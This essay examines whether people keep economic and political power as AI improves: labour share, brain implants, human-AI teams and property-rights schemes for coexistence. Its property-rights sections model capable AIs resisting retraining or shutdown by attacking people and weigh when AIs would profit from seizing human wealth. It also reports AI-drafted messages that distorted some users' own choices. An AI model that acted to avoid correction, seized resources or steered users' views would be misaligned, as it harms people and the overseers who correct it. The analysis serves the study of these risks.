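If people's work is becoming less necessary, workers should be getting a smaller share of what the economy produces, as they are in the United States. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of business output outside farming at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On another measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of all income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which that figure is below half.

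Most of the fall in labour's share came before AI could do much office work. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour's share in the business series was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The drop to that range accounts for roughly 9 to 12 of the 13.5 percentage points lost since 1960. This long decline is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, though they used a different series, which covers the whole economy. The business figures still suggest that American workers' position was weakening long before AI could replace them.

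According to Reuters, Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced ones in some sectors. These workers may be losing out to colleagues who use AI rather than to AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone.

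The figures also don't show which side of the argument is right, because we would expect the labour share to fall both if humanity were losing its influence and if power were moving from workers to human owners. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) notes that corporate profits reached a record share of income at the same time, and those profits still belong to people and the funds that invest for them. Workers have not become poorer on average either. Their hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent.

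Disputes show more directly whether workers still have influence. In October 2024 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they ratified in early 2025 raises wages by about 62 per cent over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, although their employers wanted the freedom to install it. The dockworkers used their ability to stop trade to keep out machines that would remove that ability. The contract expires in 2030, when the machines will be better and the dockworkers will have to win the ban again.

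## Keeping people useful: human-AI teams and brain-computer interfaces

The dockworkers kept their jobs by keeping machines out of the ports. Supporters of merging with AI instead think people can stay useful by working so closely with AI that the two act as one, either by sharing tasks or through brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate brain activity. People will generally stay needed this way only if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

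### The case for merging

Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He expected conflict between two species that both want to be dominant, and thought people and AI should form "one team" instead. Otherwise, people might turn out to be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Elon Musk used the same image in 2014 and, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, wrote in April 2025 that it increasingly seemed to be true.

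Altman's idea of a merge is broad enough to include both electrodes in the brain and simply becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, and his evidence was that phones "control us" and that he found it very hard to resist being steered by social media algorithms. People could become deeply merged with AI in this sense without keeping any influence.

Musk's argument is about speed. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a 2024 interview, he estimates that people communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a day. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.) AI systems might exchange trillions of bits per second, so for them a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants and aims in the long term for a faster connection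 between people and AI. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into "small corners of the world", and he fears that without a faster connection AI might do the same to humans.

He also suggests that a fast AI might bother with slow people because they could be its "source of will". The cortex, which does the brain's planning, is much cleverer than the older parts that produce hunger and desire, yet it spends much of its effort satisfying those drives. AI could become another layer that serves the rest. This is a fair reply to the assumption that the cleverer part must always take charge. But the cortex can't leave the body it shares with the older parts, while an AI system in a data centre doesn't depend on any particular person's brain.

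In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) expects control of AI from outside to hold for only a few years, and thinks that AI should learn people's values and intentions directly from their brains. Brain recordings might well help developers build AI that wants what people want. That would be valuable, but it would not keep people necessary. Once AI had learned enough from the recordings, it would no longer need those people, just as the kingdom in the harbour story no longer needed pilots after its surveyors had charted the shoals.

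Investors have begun to back the idea. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and others. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can).

McCoy, who now works on coevolution full-time, suspects that "we are on track for permanent human disempowerment". In the post that Huffman reproduces, McCoy writes that if people build superintelligent AI, "we should make ourselves superintelligent as well". Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge probably couldn't be stopped. But McCoy's version requires AI developers to wait, so it depends on how soon neurotechnology can make anyone smarter.

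### What brain implants can do now

The best-documented user of a brain implant is a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a computer translates the activity into the sounds of English, and a language model picks the most likely words. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself.

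This changed one man's life, but it is still slow. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute and the record for an implant at 78, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a different device that let one participant type up to 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements.

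Neuralink had 21 trial participants by January 2026, according to Reuters. The company reported that several of them controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, slightly above the usual 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). Neuralink calls its product Telepathy, but *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* explains that such systems decode commands like "move the cursor" and don't exchange thoughts. It adds that most information about Neuralink's results comes from trial registrations and the company's own posts.

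All these devices restore abilities that illness or injury has taken away. Musk hopes to go much further, and in 2024 he thought implants might reach a million bits per second within about five years. That is 100,000 times the rate Neuralink's participants have reached, and the obstacle may be people's own speed rather than the implant. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, which found that people type, move, perceive and remember at roughly 10 bits per second. The figure counts only choices that change the outcome, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard.

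People with healthy hands and voices have this limit too, so it probably comes from how fast they can form and choose their next action. If so, extra electrodes would record more brain activity without helping anyone decide faster. The measurements so far are consistent with this. By the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter of English, 56 words a minute is around 6 bits per second.

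Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a far higher rate for the company's implant, over 200 bits per second, but in sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the animals and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The result shows that the device can capture a lot of information about hearing, but it doesn't show how fast a sheep or a person could send instructions.

To avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue, Merge Labs plans to read brain activity with ultrasound, helped by proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. Core Memory notes that most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a usable form. No current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars to make. Blania says the work will "probably take many years".

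Raising intelligence is harder still. The closest result may come from a 2018 experiment, led by the neuroscientist Robert Hampson, on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. His team recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, while patients remembered images correctly, then stimulated the same region with those patterns. The patients' memory scores rose by roughly a third. Nobody has shown that an implant makes healthy people better at reasoning. McCoy's plan would therefore require AI developers to hold back until someone has invented such a device, tested it and given it to enough people to matter.

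It also matters who those people would be. Torres predicts that rich technologists would keep the merge for themselves, while Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs, wants the technology to reach "as many people as possible". If Torres is right, augmentation would protect a small group and leave everyone else weaker than both that group and the AI.

### The human bottleneck

Suppose a person must do a fraction f of a task and AI does the rest s times as fast as people used to. A task that once took one day now takes f + (1 − f)/s days, so the speed-up is

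1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl applied the same reasoning in 1967 to computers that split their work among several processors. If a person does 5 per cent of the original work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the team finishes about 17 times as fast as before. AI alone would finish 100 times as fast. The person's share now takes up 84 per cent of the team's time.

| Person's share of the task | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Highest possible |
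|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

As AI gets faster, a team that includes a person falls further behind AI working alone. If the person does 5 per cent of the work, AI alone is about 1.4 times as fast as the team when AI is 10 times as fast as people, and 51 times as fast when AI is 1,000 times as fast as people.

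Enhancement could reduce this delay. If an implant lets the person work e times as fast, AI alone is faster than the team by a factor of fs/e + (1 − f). To keep this gap constant, e has to grow by the same factor as s. If AI goes from 100 to 1,000 times unenhanced human speed, implants have to make people ten times as fast as they were. A single improvement, however large, therefore helps only until AI's next few advances.

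*How Humans Will Achieve Immortality by Transcending Biology* predicts that Neuralink's engineers would get implants that made them smarter, use their new abilities to design better implants, and then repeat the process. This is possible in principle, but each round would require surgery and long trials, and AI is already helping to improve AI without either.

The person's share can also shrink because people hand over more decisions. A company that cut human involvement from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would speed up its work, and its accounts might look the same as if an implant had made its staff five times as fast. But staff with implants would still make all their old decisions, whereas staff whose involvement was cut would have given up four-fifths of their part in the work.

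Supporters of human-AI teams can reply that people add judgement, which often matters more than speed. A region that needs one dam has little use for six in the same time, and a drug trial has to wait for its patients whether or not a person reads the results. Where mistakes do serious harm, a person who prevents a few of them may easily justify the delay. This reply is strong as long as people's judgement is better than a second AI system's.

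The same reply weakens Musk's case for bandwidth. Approving a dam takes only one bit, which people can already send easily. The slow part is understanding the plans well enough to decide. If people are to be AI's source of will, they need help understanding such plans much more than they need a faster way to send commands.

Rules may also require a person. If the law says that a doctor must approve every prescription, AI can't legally do the job alone, however fast it is. But the rule works only where it applies, and it becomes more expensive to keep as AI gets faster. A doctor could also follow it by approving prescriptions without thinking about them.

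### Do people still improve the work?

Studies usually find that human-AI teams outperform people working alone, which shows that AI is useful to people. To find out whether people are still useful to AI, researchers have to compare the team with AI working alone.

Chess once suggested that people could stay useful by working with computers. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which people played with computers' help. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which program to trust in which position. But chess programs kept improving, and a player who overrules the best of them now usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess,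 where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options. Tasks where they created something looked more promising, but few experiments tested these.

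Most of the AI in those experiments was much weaker than today's, but that doesn't necessarily help the case for teams. The pattern suggests that adding people makes results worse once AI is better than they are at a task, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

Later medical studies support this. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in October 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted those models named one in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources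 such as a search engine.

Many participants in Bean's study left out important symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from those the models gave them. Better communication could therefore improve some teams, as supporters of brain-computer interfaces hope. But the participants could already type quickly enough, and a faster connection would not have helped them recognize which facts mattered.

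AI can still be a great help to professionals. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, covered nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant check their decisions made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those without it. The study didn't test the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians improved on what the AI could do without them.

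Mathematics in 2026 gives the best evidence that some people still add something to AI's work. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in September by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works with Claude models at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, that this can happen with no outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, even the agents' proof began with an idea from a team that included people.

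AI with little human help produced more results. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. People posed the problems but did little of the solving.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the two companies used different models and nobody has published what Claude would have achieved without Alpöge and Buckmaster. The results fit the idea that a few leading experts can still improve AI's work on the hardest problems, but they are less encouraging for the many mathematicians who might otherwise have spent a year on one of the 372.

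### Keeping the job but losing the decision

A team can keep a human member whose judgement no longer affects the result. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is accurate, the software made nearly all of the decisions officially attributed to the doctors.

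This can happen without anyone taking away the person's authority. When AI is usually right, a reviewer who checks its work carefully finds few errors, so the effort starts to seem like a waste of time. The reviewer checks less and gets out of practice. When they do overrule the AI, they are more often wrong, and their employer starts to discourage overruling it. The AI may also choose which facts and options they see. In the end they approve whatever it recommends, and they keep the job because a law or a customer requires a person's signature.

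An organisation can test whether a human reviewer is catching the AI's errors by planting some among its recommendations, much as airports show security staff fake images of weapons. If the reviewer misses nearly all of the planted errors, removing that reviewer would have little effect beyond changing who is blamed for mistakes.

People can also lose their part in a decision before they make it, if AI forms the views they base it on. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude. The research team, which included two people from Anthropic, used software that analysed the conversations without showing them to anyone. The paper considers people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

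The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into caring more about jobs than trees, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think. In each case the person can still formally comment to the authorities, but the comment no longer expresses their own informed view.

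The team measured the potential for this because a conversation seldom shows what someone does afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred less than once in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages almost word for word, and came straight back for the next. A few later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

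In feedback that users sent to Anthropic, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team couldn't explain why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If that holds elsewhere, a company that trains AI to please its users may make the problem worse, and many users will prefer the result.

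The low rates are reassuring about ordinary use, but they come from personal conversations, which provide little evidence about teams at work. The paper also distinguishes disempowerment from losing a skill. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. By this standard, people could safely hand over a lot of work to AI, as long as they kept the skills they need to understand their situation and act on their own values.

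### People as mitochondria

Some supporters of merging cite cases in which two organisms evolved into one. *Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism* uses them to argue that people and AI should be seen as a hybrid. The most famous case is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that settled inside another microbe between one and two billion years ago. They became indispensable to nearly all complex life, and their descendants are far more numerous than they could have been outside a host.

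Ultraphyte's *Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013) reverses the comparison and asks whether people are becoming "the mitochondria of our machines". Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have kept 37. Some of the others moved to the cell nucleus, and many disappeared. The nucleus now holds the genes for almost all the thousand or more proteins that mitochondria use. Mitochondria can't live outside the cell, and the cell breaks down those that work badly.

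Mitochondria have not become completely passive. In many plants, certain mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, so these genes can spread if the plant makes more seeds instead, even though genes in the nucleus lose pollen as one of their two routes to the next generation. Plants have repeatedly evolved nuclear genes that restore the pollen. Mitochondria can affect the outcome only because they have kept some genes of their own, a little like a weaker people that has kept its own courts. This suggests that anyone who merged with AI should be careful about which abilities they gave up.

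Mitochondria also have some protection that people would lack. They reproduce inside their cell, so they usually die if it does, and the cell usually dies if they fail. An AI system that worked with a person could be copied, moved to another computer or assigned to someone else. To give people the same protection, developers would have to build AI that couldn't run without its human partner, and they would have strong commercial reasons not to.

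Even mitochondria have turned out to be replaceable. In 2016 biologists led by Anna Karnkowska reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had none. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in another way. Its ancestors still needed mitochondria for one essential job, assembling the small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. Then those ancestors picked up bacterial genes that could do the same job, and the mitochondria disappeared.

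## Putting people and AI under the same law of property

Unlike mitochondria, people can own land, shares and savings, which keep earning income after their owners stop working. Some writers therefore hope that people could live safely beside AI even after it outperforms them at everything, if both are subject to the same property law.

Three versions of this idea differ in what they require of people. The version by Robin Hanson, an economist, requires only that people have savings. The version by Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, requires that people have something to trade. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training material to AI developers, argues that AIs would spare even human owners who produce nothing.

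### Retiring among robots

In 2009 Hanson asked readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would want low prices and a law that kept their lives and savings safe, but would not insist that the locals be weak, stupid or share their values. Hanson thinks people should want the same from robots that far surpass them. If the robots keep peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

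The protection depends largely on people and robots sharing the same law. Robots could repeal a special law for people without losing anything themselves, but they would always need property law for dealing with each other. Hanson doesn't explain why they couldn't keep that law among themselves and stop applying it to people. Retirees abroad also have protections that people among robots would lack. They can leave, their own government can complain, and the locals expect to grow old themselves.

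### Turning a fight into trade

Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and a capable AI will want to prevent that. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, which here means trying to disable the other permanently. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
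|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks too, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

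A peace treaty would not help, because no court would remain to punish the side that broke it. A legal right not to be deleted would help only a little. It would take value from people and give it to AIs, so AIs would doubt that people would keep honouring it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Courts can enforce small deals that benefit both sides, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In the example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

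Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would also help the two sides reach the peaceful outcome, by showing AIs that people intend to trade.

The model is weaker than it looks because it gives later trades the same value as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting, or counting later gains for less, would generally just mean that peace needed more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. A 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that trading will stop for good has the same effect. Peace is worth more than an attack only if each side expects, on average, at least 1,667 trades.

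Both sides must also keep expecting this. In the model, an attacker forfeits everything it earned from earlier trades. A real attacker could keep those earnings, so it would weigh the gains from attacking only against the gains from future trades.

The question is therefore how long people will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, at a cost of $500 in lost work. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines and use the chips for something more valuable. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to keep the energy and do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would no longer protect people once human work had no value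 to AIs.

### Why AIs might spare owners who produce nothing

Assadi tries to remove this dependence on human work. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's private and state property, worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the Constitution, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that seized human property would have the same reason to worry about their own.

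Assadi's main evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated factories, land and grain between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war caused part of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened almost everyone who owned or grew anything, so we can learn little from the case about what happens when a government robs one easily identified group.

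Filan, his interviewer, objected that property rights are valuable because they get useful workers and investors to do useful things. If people did nothing useful, he argued, AIs could decide that only the useful may own property, and AIs with jobs would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete, so an AI that expects newer models to replace it has good reason to oppose such a rule. He added that even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hold back from imposing it, because frightened weaker AIs could go on strike or demand higher pay.

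### When would seizure pay?

Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If AIs seize the human share, they own everything. But there is a chance q that AIs then start to fear for their own property, and in that case a fraction L of all wealth disappears. On average, seizure leaves AIs with 1 − qL of the original total, compared with 1 − h if they leave people alone. It pays when

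h > qL

Taking people's property is profitable when their share of the wealth is larger than the expected loss from shaken confidence. All the figures in the table are invented, including the assumption that a loss of confidence would destroy 40 per cent of all wealth.

| Rule that AIs adopt | Chance that AIs fear being next | Expected loss | Does it pay to seize 1%? | 5%? | 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
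| None that anyone trusts | 75% | 30% | No | No | No |
| Only the useful may own property | 25% | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Only AIs may own property | 5% | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |

The human share is equally valuable in every row, but the rows differ in how confident AIs are that the seizures will stop with people. Assadi's answer to Filan succeeds against the rule about usefulness, since any AI might one day become useless, but it fails against a rule that only AIs may own property, since that rule would still protect an obsolete AI.

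If people could destroy 4 per cent of all wealth while defending themselves, the loss in the bottom row would rise to nearly 6 per cent, and seizing a 5 per cent share would no longer be profitable.

A small group of AIs would have more to gain from seizing people's wealth than AIs as a whole would. Suppose the strongest AIs own 30 of every 100 units of wealth, weaker AIs own 50 and people own 20. If the strongest take everything people have, they hold 50. An expected loss of 30 per cent leaves them with 35, still more than the 30 they started with. They gain from seizure even in the top row, because the weaker AIs bear much of the loss. To deter them, the weaker AIs would have to impose further losses by striking or fighting.

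The formula also implies that AIs have less reason to seize people's property as people's share of total wealth shrinks, so people might be safest from seizure when they own almost nothing that AIs want. Alaska's $1 trillion, for example, is well under 1 per cent of Americans' wealth. If the other states seized it, even a slight loss of confidence in property rights would cost them more than they gained.

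### How strong are the premises?

Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs. He accepts that property rights would not stop a single AI that could run an economy alone, since it would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance that AI software rapidly improves itself at 5 to 10 per cent. His estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each improvement speeds up the next. Assadi thinks this is about as likely as not on recent figures, but less likely if the supply of chips stays fixed and AI has to generate all its own data. He published this around the start of 2026. OpenAI has since reported how much its agents speed up its research, and that report is a reason to put the chance higher.

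An economy with a billion AI workers might contain only a handful of independent owners. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with the same goals might act as a single party, and only a few companies train the leading models.

His argument also depends on AIs finding it hard to act together. He argues that even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information or can't commit to keeping a promise. AIs might build another AI to enforce their bargains, but one of them could hide a flaw in it. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will cooperate on everything. But excluding people would take far less cooperation, and human governments have often stripped a single group of its property.

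Assadi answers worries about superior organisation by pointing out that Amazon doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach. But that man has a government that is stronger than Amazon and can vote in its elections, and he would be in more danger if Amazon ran the courts.

The argument from obsolescence applies only to AIs that keep their own wealth and still care about it after newer models overtake them. An AI might spend everything while it was still useful, or leave its wealth to a successor with the same goals. Developers might keep upgrading it so that it never became obsolete. AIs like these would have much less to fear from a rule against useless owners.

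Assadi expects alliances that include both people and AIs, rather than AIs united against people, noting that most of the ways to divide the world in two never lead to war. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a division between humans and AIs more likely, citing Haiti, whose first ruler after the slave revolution ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. This is one of the better arguments for AI rights. But if people become the only large group of owners who never produce anything, that division will be easy to see whatever rights AIs have.

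Filan's most awkward example in the AXRP interview was pigs. If people strongly feared setting a precedent, they would stop killing pigs in the hope that future AIs would spare people. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone's right to life, and that most people have never thought about the connection, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian, even though they have thought about the connection more than most people. Apparently they think pigs and people are different enough that killing pigs doesn't set a precedent for killing people.

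Assadi's last premise is that AI will arrive gradually. He argues that its abilities are so uneven that AIs will work alongside people for a long time, and that by the time they no longer need people, they will depend on laws that people wrote. AIs may join the workforce this way, but they do not own property yet, and Assadi thinks they shouldn't until they have goals that persist from one task to the next. Governments would have to change the law to let AIs own property after they acquired such goals but before they stopped needing people, and that period may be short.

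Even if AIs arrive gradually, one of them could start a chain reaction by seizing some property. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing this, after which others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. Assadi answered that AIs might police each other. He guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

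### India's princes, Tasmania and the Cherokee

Assadi also argues from history that stronger societies seldom take everything. His best example is British India, where hundreds of princes kept their lands and titles until independence in 1947. The rulers of Hyderabad, one of the largest states, kept theirs until India invaded in 1948.

India's princes survived because they were useful to the British and risky to provoke, not because British owners feared losing their own property next. In the decade before 1857 the East India Company, which then governed British India, annexed several states, in some cases because the ruler had died without a natural son. A huge rebellion in 1857 showed how dangerous this was. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the British came to rely on loyal princes to govern about two-fifths of the country cheaply.

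Independent India did not need the princes in the same way. It took over their states and promised them pensions, which it wrote into the constitution. In 1970 the Supreme Court blocked an attempt to end the princes' privileges, so in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution and stopped the pensions. Everyone knew who was a prince, and other Indians had little reason to think they would be next.

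In Tasmania, by contrast, the original inhabitants lost all their land. War and disease killed most of the several thousand Aboriginal people there within about thirty years of British settlement in 1803. The government sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the nearby islands. Assadi says that the two sides shared no law, and that they could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

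That last claim is wrong. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the surviving groups and persuaded or pressed most of them to leave. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country freely under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. They had been able to bargain, but nobody could make the government keep its word.

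The colony's courts applied British law to Aboriginal people and hanged Aboriginal men for killing settlers, but the colony did not recognise Aboriginal people as owners of the land. A shared law can therefore punish people without protecting what they have. Assadi's proposal would avoid this danger at first, because people already own property, but it doesn't guarantee that the law will always recognise them as owners.

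He treats the removal of the Cherokee as a mistake by President Jackson, who in his view abandoned Jefferson's more sensible policy and taught other Native nations not to trust the United States. But Jefferson had wanted much of the same land. In 1802 his administration promised Georgia to buy out the Native claims there as soon as it could do so peacefully. Native nations also kept signing treaties, often under pressure, until Congress ended treaty-making in 1871.

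The Cherokee removal is a bigger problem for Assadi's theory than for his history. Georgia's lottery of Cherokee land did not make white Americans afraid for their own farms, because they understood that the rule applied only to Native nations.

Two older cases that Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote suggest when such fear does spread. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses. English law already treated Jews as a separate class, and Parliament granted the king an unusually large tax that same year, so Christian owners evidently did not feel threatened. In Portugal, the Inquisition imprisoned merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, and seized their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans to the prisoners. They couldn't tell which borrower would be next, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant.

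People would therefore be safer if AIs had lent them money or owned shares in the same companies, because those AIs would lose money whenever somebody robbed a person.

### Losing property without a breach of the law

Assadi's argument rules out total seizure, but people could still lose nine-tenths of what they own if AIs treated them as Jefferson planned to treat Native nations. In the AXRP interview, Assadi describes Jefferson's plan as a "semi-coerced sale". Nations that adopted settlers' farming methods would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and would trade most of the rest for tools and training. Assadi calls this economically rational, though not necessarily just.

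Later American policy shows how a group can lose its land through a combination of sale, debt and tax under ordinary property law. In 1887 Congress began forcing the division of reservations into individual plots, and by 1934 about 27 million acres, or roughly two-thirds of the land in those plots, had passed out of Native ownership. Some buyers used fraud, but many owners sold because they were poor or lost their land because they could not pay their debts or taxes.

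Taxes can have this effect even when owners and buyers belong to the same people. In 1793 the East India Company required Bengal's landlords to pay a fixed cash tax and auctioned the estates of those who missed a payment. Within about twenty years many old families had lost their land, mostly to other Indians. Governments can also destroy savings by printing money. Until late 1923 German courts held that a mark counted the same toward a debt however little it could buy, so borrowers could repay pre-war debts in worthless paper.

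An AI economy could put similar pressure on people who own homes. Suppose a family earns $50,000 a year and pays a 1 per cent tax on a property worth $500,000. If AI companies' demand for land makes the property ten times as valuable and the tax rate stays the same, the tax rises from $5,000 to $50,000, which is the family's entire income. They will probably sell the property, which would leave them much richer but without the land.

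People's share of wealth could also be diluted, as ancestry can be, even if they sold nothing and grew richer. Suppose they begin with 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs with 10 per cent, and both earn 5 per cent a year after inflation. AIs reinvest everything. People spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by only 1 per cent a year. After a century people are 2.7 times as rich as at the start but own only 16 per cent of the total.

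### Owning property without having a say

Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, had both problems. In 1853 a predecessor had handed the province of Berar to British administrators to pay for troops under British command. In the 1920s the Nizam asked for it back. The viceroy refused in 1926 and told him that no Indian ruler could negotiate with Britain as an equal. In 1937 *Time* magazine called the Nizam the richest man in the world. His fortune was secure, but he could not change the decision about Berar.

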